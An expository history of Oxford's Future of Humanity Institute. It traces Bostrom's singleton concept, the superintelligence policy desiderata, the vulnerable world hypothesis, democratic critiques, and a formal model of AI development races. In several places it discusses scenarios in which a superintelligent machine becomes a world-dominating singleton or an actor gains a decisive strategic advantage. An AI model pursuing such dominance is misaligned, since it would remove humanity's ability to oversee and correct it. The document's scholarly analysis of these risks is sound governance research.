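# From singleton theory to empirical AI governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

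## Singletons, global coordination and the Oxford institute before 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including human extinction. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005. That year he also wrote a short note on what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He argued that without one, the world may be unable to solve certain global coordination problems, in which states, firms or people acting separately produce an outcome that all could avoid by acting together. About a decade later, FHI began to study how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI), and its researchers worked on formal models, opinion surveys, historical cases and the design of institutions. They were still concerned about coordination,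 but it is harder to say whether they still accepted Bostrom's answer to it, partly because his early papers make several claims about singletons, and some could be true even if others are false.

### What counts as a singleton

The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, which a philosophy journal printed in 2006, Bostrom (2005) gives the top-level agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

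The definition allows the agency to take many forms. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify, as could a superintelligent machine if no other entity was strong enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also uses "agency" in a broader sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as a singleton, even without a formal institution or agreement.

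One of his examples is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can monitor one another well enough to spot cheats, outsiders are better off joining, and eventually everyone does. If the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, it counts as a singleton even without a ruler.

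A world government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one of many types of singleton. A singleton does not have to resemble a large bureaucracy. It could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants could choose its goals by election. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security. According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. He wanted one word for them because a species with that ability might develop very differently over the long run from one without it.

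This breadth makes it hard to distinguish a singleton from any fully successful scheme of global cooperation. If a sufficiently strict and universal moral code is a singleton, a sufficiently strict and universal treaty might be one too. But a singleton must also have supremacy over a whole domain, so a treaty that reliably stopped one weapon and did nothing else would solve a coordination problem without being close to a singleton.

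### Four problems and a warning

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve and that a world with many independent powers at the top perhaps could not.

The first problem is arms races. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), explains how they could arise from weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building machines and materials atom by atom. Such weapons might create unstable arms races, in which each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other side does, and unstable crises, in which each side does better by striking first. Foresight alone does not prevent arms races, since people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway. The 2005 note adds that arms races are costly even when they never end in war.

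The second problem is a race to colonize space. Bostrom relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the colonizers that spread fastest put all their resources into sending out more colonizers. Competition consumes resources that a coordinated civilization could have used for something it valued.

The third problem is extreme inequality. A state, a small elite or even one person might gain a decisive technological advantage, for example from superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might well form a singleton in the process, but argues that a singleton that already existed before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more equally.

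Bostrom makes his most careful argument about the last problem, harmful evolutionary pressure, in an appendix to the 2002 paper. The argument has eleven steps, and he says it is a suggestive story, not a rigorous proof. Biological evolution is slow because people reproduce slowly. Machine intelligences, or human minds running on computers, could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves, so selection among them would be fast. Some of them would spend part of their resources on activities with no economic return, which Bostrom calls "hobbies" and which might include most of what people now value. These hobbyists would lose ground to competitors without hobbies. If property rights were nearly perfect, the hobbyists would lose only their relative share of a growing total, but otherwise they might disappear.

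A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a neighbouring society could decline to do so, put all its resources into growth and eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that protection may work only if there is one independent agent at the highest level. This conclusion depends on whether a single society that refuses to cooperate can undo the efforts of all the others, which would make partial agreements worth little. If the others can contain it, several independent powers might be able to protect their hobbyists.

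He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. In a divided world, a badly governed country faces some correction. Rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the example of happier places may encourage reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance or mind control it might last forever. He had already counted such outcomes among the existential risks in his 2002 paper, which defined these as events that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. One of the paper's examples is a repressive world regime set up by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals.

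Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately preserving a variety of societies within it. This safeguard is weak because it depends on the singleton itself, which might go bad. He also sees risks in trying to create a singleton, especially if one nation tried to do so by force while others were strong enough to resist, but he adds that trying to prevent one could also do harm.

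### Diagnosis, remedy and forecast

These two papers claim that some of the gravest dangers come from failures of global coordination, that a single top-level agency could solve the underlying problems, and that such an agency will probably form. The three claims rest on different kinds of support, and people can accept the first while rejecting the other two.

The diagnosis rests on argument, most of it familiar from economics. Reducing an existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits, including those who contribute nothing, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Some risks are also beyond the power of any one country to reduce. Bostrom imagines that most countries ban a destructive form of nanotechnology and enforce the ban, while a few less scrupulous ones carry on. The ban would then do little to make anyone safer. Paying the remaining countries to join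 might also fail, because strategic bargaining can prevent a treaty even when everyone would gain if all countries joined. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of history, but it does concern technologies whose dangers nobody had observed, so it supports the existence of the problem better than it supports any estimate of its size.

The claim that a singleton could solve coordination problems is close to true by definition, because Bostrom treats this ability as the essential property of any singleton. It is harder to show that nothing weaker would do, and he says only that the problems "may be unsolvable" in a world of many independent powers. His earlier advice was more varied. For arms races, he recommends in the 2002 paper a gradual move from national strength towards an integrated international security system, and leaves open which policies would achieve it. For an emergency in which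 a state refuses to regulate a technology that could destroy the world, he defends pre-emptive action by a powerful nation or a coalition, using force if persuasion fails. A coalition that intervenes once against one weapon is not a singleton. He uses the word "singleton" only in the paper's appendix, in connection with evolutionary pressure, and extended the remedy to the other three problems in the 2005 note.

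The note does not compare a singleton with the alternatives on any of them. It says that a singleton's drawbacks, and whether they outweigh its benefits, depend on its form and on how severe the problems are. This is sensible, but most of the work remains, because someone would still have to ask what a particular institution could enforce, who would join it and how often similar schemes had failed.

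In 2002 Bostrom called it an open question whether a singleton would form. In 2005 he repeated that it was open, but gave his opinion that the "singleton hypothesis" was more likely true than not. His first argument was that a long historical trend towards higher levels of social organization would end in a singleton if it continued. The trend runs from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organizations and regional alliances.

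This is weak evidence. The later items on the list differ in kind from the earlier ones, because a nation state can usually overrule the cities inside it, while a regional alliance seldom has that power over its members. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom mentions as the most ambitious attempts at limited world government, had neither of the powers in his definition. The hypothesis is only that a singleton will form eventually, so a century without one could not refute it.

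Bostrom also offers some mechanisms besides the trend. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, communication technology and AI could make a singleton easier to create, while widespread cryptography could make a centralized one harder. Support might grow after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Or one agency might gain a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. He attaches no probability to any of these routes. The last one would require nobody's consent, and it could produce the bad singleton he warns about. Someone who believed the forecast would therefore have reason to care more about which singleton forms than about whether one does.

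### From the singleton to AI governance

Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, wrote a history of the institute that he describes as neither unbiased nor complete. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) lists singletons among the basic concepts that FHI invented, but the idea is slightly older than the institute. Bostrom describes his note on singletons as a write-up of remarks he had published in 2002. Oxford's archive record for Bostrom (2002) places him at Yale when the article appeared, three years before FHI existed.

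AI was not the institute's main subject at first. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, concerned the ethics of human enhancement, and in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director. The focus shifted to AI through a book on existential risk that Bostrom started writing in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety. Sandberg writes that people at the institute gradually came to see technical safety as insufficient. Even if somebody worked out how to build a safe system, getting developers and governments to build and use it safely would be a separate problem.

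Two newcomers did much of the early work on that problem. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate of FHI, according to the speaker's note for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a CISAC talk at Stanford. He joined the institute in 2017 to set up its governance programme. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, came to FHI as a volunteer and at first helped with the most basic office tasks.

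In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks. They describe machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and early versions that might quickly build better ones. They assume, without trying to prove it, that such machines will arrive this century.

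The paper also uses the term decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This is close to the "decisive lead" of the 2005 note. It differs from a singleton, which is a world order that an actor with such an advantage could create but might not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor might use the advantage to stabilize the world if a coordination failure threatened humanity's survival, an idea close to what Bostrom (2017) called "conditional stabilization" in a set of slides.

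AI governance is a wider subject than either term. It is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions under which people build and use AI. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, distinguishes it from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build the systems. Governance deals with whether the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, time and organizational support to do so for the benefit of humanity. The definition neither assumes nor excludes a single agency at the top.

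*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) was the first version of the policy paper. A research group on the global politics of AI began at Yale the same year, and the Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counts both groups as its predecessors and says Dafoe founded it within FHI in 2018. It became an independent non-profit in 2021, and Sandberg says this was to escape university bureaucracy. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

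## Normative analysis: policy aims for superintelligence and the case for global control

Bostrom's 2005 note described problems that a singleton could solve, but gave little guidance on what people should want from any scheme for controlling a powerful technology. He took up that question with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn in a policy paper that began as a working paper in 2016, reached version 4.3 in 2018 and became a chapter of the Oxford University Press book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. The paper is a normative analysis of what people should aim for, and it reports no original experiment or survey. It lists twelve desiderata, or properties that a good policy for superintelligence would have, but doesn't recommend a particular law or institution. One of the desiderata involves singletons directly.

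### The vector field method

Any such list is open to dispute because people disagree about what policy is for. Bostrom and colleagues start from whatever values a person already has and ask in which direction superintelligence should change that person's priorities. They neither argue that one moral or political standard is correct nor assume one and work out what follows from it.

Their example is economic equality. Let X be the weight that someone thinks states should give equality under present conditions. X is high for an egalitarian and may be close to zero for a libertarian. Superintelligence might bring special circumstances, Y, such as machines that can do almost all human work. The weight that the same person should give equality under Y is f_Y(X), where f is a rule that turns the old weight into the new one. In the simplest case, f adds the same amount for everybody. On an invented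 scale of ten, the egalitarian might move from 8 to 9 and the libertarian from 1 to 2. They would still disagree, but both would have moved by the same amount. The rule can also be more complicated. People might need to rethink what they mean by equality, because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would matter more.

In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way someone in that position should move. The term is a metaphor, and the paper doesn't measure anyone's X or calculate a value of f.

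The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had unrelated implications for every ideology, f would be just a lookup table with one entry per ideology, and analysts would have to go back to defending or assuming particular standards. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that some patterns exist. They also leave out patterns that would be bad for everyone if everyone followed them. If new circumstances gave two rivals stronger reasons to attack each other, "attack more" would be a pattern, but neither rival would want it as a general policy.

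Even a clear pattern shows only the direction of a change, not how large it should be or whether it outweighs someone's other commitments. The method also takes Y as given. It can show what people with different values should conclude if superintelligence arrives in the form Bostrom and colleagues describe, but not that it will. They seem to have become more careful about this. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they wrote that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". In the later abstract, they call it a speculative prospect.

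The method's name was also a late addition. The 2016 version only alluded to the approach, according to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong.

### Twelve aims and the circumstances behind them

The desiderata fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Each is supposed to follow from some way a world with superintelligence would differ from today's.

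Efficiency concerns the total amount of good available, regardless of how it is divided. Superintelligence could raise wealth, health and lifespans so far that wasting the opportunity would be an unusually large loss. This supports expeditious progress, the aim that safe superintelligence should arrive eventually and that its benefits should come soon enough for people alive today to enjoy some of them. The authors think the risk of AI destroying humanity would not be very small, so they make AI safety an aim. They want techniques that make AI behave as intended without excessive cost or delay, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. Fast change could also break existing agreements and lead to hasty or outdated regulation, so the authors add non-turbulence, the aim of avoiding large losses from chaos and conflict. The fourth efficiency aim, conditional stabilization, responds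 to the danger of catastrophic coordination failures.

The case for speed is a good test of the method because people's values do not all favor moving policy in the same direction. One exception, acknowledged in a footnote, is people who care little about living much longer. They might want to postpone superintelligence until they are close to death, since its arrival could be dangerous. Someone who thinks that nobody should build it at all has even less reason to accept the aim. One could reply that such a person should still want any superintelligence that does arrive to be safe and useful, but that is an argument for safety and does not support speed.

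Allocation is about who gets what. Everyone would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, whether or not they had agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If the transition to superintelligence could kill her, fairness requires that she receive some of the benefits if it goes well. They call this aim universal benefit, and FHI researchers later turned benefit sharing into a proposal for AI companies, the Windfall Clause. The fairness argument applies only to people who give fairness some weight, but there is also a more selfish reason to share, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so they should prefer a scheme that, like insurance, guarantees them part of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, because most people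 would rather control their own life for certain than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

Superintelligence could also redistribute wealth and power on a large scale. The paper distinguishes concentration, in which a few people end up with more, from permutation, in which the people at the top change places with others. If machines replaced workers, more income would go to owners of capital. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and automated surveillance and policing could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Sudden technological change could make some fortunes and ruin others. These possibilities support the aim of continuity, which is to preserve a stable order and avoid more concentration or permutation than necessary.

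The remaining aim under allocation is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. In a sufficiently rich world, a tiny but nonzero share of resources could satisfy many values that have little support today. The paper's example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, this would cost $304 trillion a year. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries, so the economy would need to grow to about 50 to 75 times its 2017 size.

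That is about six doublings. Over the past century, world output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The paper cites Robin Hanson's argument that after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, in the form of emulated human brains, the economy might double every year or even every month. The arithmetic is correct, but the policy is either two centuries or a few years away, depending on which growth rate is right. Someone would also have to give away the 5%, and the paper presents this as the reason a minimum of generosity matters so much. If a state became extremely rich, it might matter little whether it gave away 0.1% or 10% of its output, but a great deal if it gave nothing.

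A footnote describes two ways to secure this minimum. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or a single extremely powerful actor could be slightly generous towards all of them. The authors are therefore neutral between a divided world and a singleton on this aim, although no one could force the single actor to be generous.

Population concerns new beings, especially digital minds that might be conscious. They could be easy to overlook, since software has no face and may have no voice, and it might be unclear what counts as mistreating them. They could also be cheap to create in vast numbers. The paper's policy aims therefore include preventing "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer.

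Bostrom and his colleagues also want a population policy. A government that supports every child whose parents cannot do so would soon run out of money if parents could copy children without limit. If digital minds could vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win elections. A society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that votes could be bought. One suggestion is that a voter who creates a new person should share their vote with that person, so that no family gains power by multiplying. These worries continue the argument about evolutionary pressure in Bostrom's 2002 paper, but here they consider specific rules as well as who could enforce them.

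Process covers how people make decisions. Superintelligence would present leaders with unfamiliar and technical problems, so the authors want decisions to reflect wisdom, technical understanding and a willingness to reason from first principles. Events might move faster than governments can negotiate treaties, so they also want a capacity for quick decisions that take effect worldwide. As an alternative, they accept slowing AI development so that institutions can keep up. Since old rules might stop working, they want institutions that can adapt. They imagine, for example, a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If one existed, consent to a deal would no longer be good evidence that the deal was fair, and people might need their own AI adviser before their consent could count.

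This heading changed between versions. In 2016, according to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, it was called "Mode" and contained only one aim, "Responsibility and wisdom". The 2018 text allows the agency that governs the transition to be individual or collective, and centralized or distributed. A singleton could meet these aims, but so could separate institutions that worked together well enough.

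### Conditional stabilization

The aim most closely connected to Bostrom's earlier work is that if global coordination would fail catastrophically without drastic measures, somebody should take the necessary measures in time. Bostrom and colleagues say this might require one or more actors to be able to establish a singleton, set up intensive global surveillance, or strictly suppress dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

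They consider several possible failures. Superintelligence might help people discover a "doomsday device" that was cheap and easy to build, and stopping its spread might require new and extreme forms of agreement and surveillance. Developers might neglect safety as they raced to be first, a danger that FHI researchers also studied with a formal model. Countries that protected digital workers from exploitation might also lose business to countries that did not.

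To prepare gradually for such failures, scholars could study global governance, including possible forms of world government, and policymakers could practise on existing coordination problems. But the authors also consider favouring a development path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage for use in an emergency.

In the 2005 note, the singleton was partly a forecast, but in the policy paper it is a contingency. A world that could handle its worst dangers through ordinary treaties would meet the aim of conditional stabilization without a singleton, because the condition for drastic measures would never hold. So someone could accept that aim and still think a singleton will never form and never should. Surveillance or the suppression of one technology might also be enough, and neither has to give anyone supremacy over a whole domain.

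Keeping such an option available could still have drawbacks. An actor able to set up a singleton at short notice must already be stronger than anyone likely to resist it, or lead a coalition that is. Everyone else would have to live with that power before any emergency and trust its holder not to use it early. This conflicts with the aim of continuity, which includes avoiding unnecessary concentrations of power. The authors don't say how to balance the option against continuity, or who should decide that a catastrophe is close enough to justify drastic measures. Who decides matters because an actor that wanted supremacy would have a strong reason to announce an emergency.

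It is also unclear whether the vector field method supports this aim. If superintelligence makes coordination failures more likely, most people should value emergency powers more than they do now. But the authors also warn that automated policing could help a regime survive without public support, which would make a bad singleton harder to remove. People who fear tyranny more than disorder might reasonably value emergency powers less as a result, and the method would then have failed on the aim with the most serious consequences.

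The aim may have been much the same in 2016. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* lists the main revisions and mentions no changes to conditional stabilization, but it is not based on a section-by-section comparison of the two versions.

### The urn of inventions

The policy paper leaves open what kind of technology would make drastic measures necessary, a question Bostrom addresses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. That paper circulated as a working paper in 2018 and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. Superintelligence plays little part in it, and most of its examples involve nuclear or biological weapons.

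Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck.

Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but others would soon have made it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal.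 Even if only a few people in every million wanted to destroy a city, they would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are involved. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

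He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, though still far less severe than human extinction.

Black balls could do their damage in different ways:

- **Easy nukes (Type-1):** A weapon becomes so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to devastate civilization.
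- **Safe first strike (Type-2a):** Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. If neither side in the Cold War had been able to protect its missiles from a surprise attack, for example, each would have had a reason to strike before the other did.
- **Worse global warming (Type-2b):** Many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating. The climate could have been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
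- **Surprising strangelets (Type-0):** A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends to take. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Two of these cases, the first strike and the warming climate, are global coordination problems of the kind the 2005 note covered. Easy nukes are different because the attackers do not want a better outcome that cooperation could secure, and an agreement among states does not stop them unless each state can control its own population. A singleton would not reliably prevent the accident either. Bostrom defines Type-0 cases as ones in which the main actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they had misjudged the risk. He cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as a real example of expert miscalculation. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and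 the actual yield was 15.

### Policing, global governance and their limits

Bostrom considers four general ways to make such a world safe. One is to stop developing technology, but he thinks a complete halt would be unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can give people more time, but it helps little if a weapon remains easier to build than any defence against it.

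Another approach is to change what people want. This might work when only a few states have access to a weapon, but it would do little against easy nukes. Suppose a new technology lets an ordinary person kill many people, and nobody knows whether the number is a million, a hundred million or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could then be anything from one to several hundred or more. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation only in the narrow range of cases where the full group was large enough to cause it and the remaining half was not. Bostrom guesses that it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

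He concludes that a general ability to deal with black balls requires much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can intervene. He estimates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1% of world output. This is true only if output is adjusted for price differences, since the total for 7.6 billion people, about $1.06 trillion, is 0.8% of 2017 output on that measure but 1.3% at market exchange rates. Getting every government to agree to use the system would probably be harder than providing the equipment.

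Global governance would deal with states that had an incentive to use a dangerous technology or to let their citizens use it. A world institution could order all countries to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carry out inspections to verify that they did. Some cases would need both global governance and monitoring within each state. If one person could release a disease that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its population would put everyone at risk.

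Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because there may not be time to respond. Building a reliable surveillance system could take years and international agreements can take decades, while instructions for a new weapon might spread in hours. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union knew about the danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, which is evidence that a visible danger does not guarantee cooperation. But he credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine states. Scholars also disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it, but notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two scholars of international security, thought the risk was always very low.

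Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents the argument as one reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, and gives no overall judgement on whether they would be desirable. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. He also repeats his earlier warning that if a world government went bad, there might be nobody able to correct it. He suggests that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties to operate, but does not claim to know whether this would work in practice.

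The world order Bostrom has in mind is narrower than a singleton in one respect. It would have to prevent great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and similar disasters, but it would not need to make states cooperate on anything else, such as taxation. Yet an institution that could reliably overrule every state on matters of national survival would have much of the supremacy that defines a singleton, even if it left other matters to states. Bostrom says a single superpower would also satisfy the argument if it were strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

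Much of Bostrom's argument is true by definition. The semi-anarchic condition is defined by a lack of strong policing, a lack of strong global governance, and a diversity of motives. If the only way to avoid devastation is to leave that condition, and motives are hard to change, then policing or governance must be strengthened. The real disagreement is about whether a black ball exists and whether narrower measures could contain it. Bostrom gives no probability for the hypothesis, although he says the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to it. A long history of invention without a black ball is some evidence that black balls are rare, but weaker evidence about new fields such as synthetic biology.

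He also recommends starting with partial measures. Governments could monitor certain laboratories more closely and check the backgrounds of people who work in them, and a few supervised companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. These steps would not protect against every black ball, but complete protection can cost more than it is worth. Bostrom does not compare the costs of partial and complete protection.

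The low threshold for devastation makes this comparison harder for Bostrom. Civilization could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, but it might never recover from a permanent world dictatorship, which he had already counted as an existential risk. By that standard, even a fairly small chance that global surveillance would lead to permanent tyranny could outweigh a larger chance of preventing a recoverable disaster. The argument for control is therefore strongest for technologies that could cause extinction, and considerably weaker for the wider class that the hypothesis covers.

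### The democratic objection

Some of the sharpest criticism of this way of thinking came from inside FHI. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher there, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, posted a critique of the whole field of existential risk studies. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the field's existing methods are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Their objections include arbitrary categories of risk and support for dangerous ways of reducing it. They also worry about "securitisation", in which people treat an issue as a security emergency and use it to justify exceptional measures.

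In the version published as a book chapter in 2024, Cremer and Kemp describe a dominant "Techno-Utopian Approach". It defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, based on assumptions from utilitarianism, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly). They object that most people do not share these values, even though the field claims to be concerned with humanity as a whole, and that the approach suits elites who themselves contribute to the risks.

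As a criticism of values, this has little force against the vulnerable world hypothesis, because someone who is not a utilitarian and does not care about the distant future can still want to prevent the deaths of more than a billion people. The vector field method was also meant to avoid depending on one set of values, and the argument that the girl in Azerbaijan deserves compensation rests on ordinary fairness.

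The policy paper is more open to criticism on other points. Its case for expeditious progress appeals to space settlement and vastly longer lives, which many people may not want or consider urgent. Bostrom and colleagues also say they aim to be somewhat neutral between common moral views, ideologies and the private interests of "influential actors". A method can be fair to all the influential actors and still leave out most of humanity, whose interests then count only if someone influential cares about fairness.

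The objection about democracy is even stronger when applied to procedure. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI might learn what people want without asking them, and that political participation might come to seem "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. They offer this to illustrate how norms might change, without endorsing it. In the later paper, Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, the power to stabilize the world need not operate only by fully legitimate means. Cremer and Kemp want the field to make its policy recommendations more democratic. That would change who decides how much freedom or sovereignty to give up to guard against a black ball, though it would not refute the claim that one may exist.

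Bostrom's reservations partly answer the charge that his argument is dangerous, since he names most of the harms a critic would raise. But he leaves other people to weigh them, and a government that wanted more surveillance could use his argument and ignore his caveats. Philosophical analysis cannot settle whether this is likely, because it is a question about politics. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, makes a related complaint that the field engages too little with sociology, social theory and critical security studies. Those subjects bear directly on Bostrom's suggestion that states could build a surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. Its safety would depend on whether officials left it off, and the best evidence on that would come from what governments have done with emergency powers in the past.

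## Formal models of AI races, openness, and attack and defence

Arms races came first on Bostrom's list of problems that a world without a singleton might be unable to solve. He didn't explain in his 2005 note what makes one race more dangerous than another, or whether anything short of a singleton could make a race safe. Formal models can help with both questions. A modeller must state who is competing, what they want and what they know, and can then change one assumption at a time to see how the danger changes.

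### A race to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

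In the model, building a safe AI is worth 1 to the team that does it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). These values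 are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, up to the maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.3 and still be sure of winning, so the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the probability falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the rival would have a reason to overtake, because it could win with safety of almost 0.5 and expect a payoff of about that much, compared with 0.4 from staying behind. Once enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

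A race can therefore be safe even if the teams remain separate and nobody governs them. A singleton could remove the danger by ending the competition, but in this example a bigger lead or less enmity would also remove it. This counts against the claim that only a singleton can prevent a dangerous race. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's pessimism about real states, because enmity is a fixed input to the model, which doesn't show whether rivals can reduce it.

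### What the teams know, and how many there are

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Since a team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning all precautions, μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

The paper compares three cases. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

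Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for some illustrative values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Ignorance is never more dangerous than information in this model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close each have a reason to take fewer precautions than the other. A team without this information can't tell whether it is in either position. Private information is usually safer than public information, but public information is safer when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, as in the third row.

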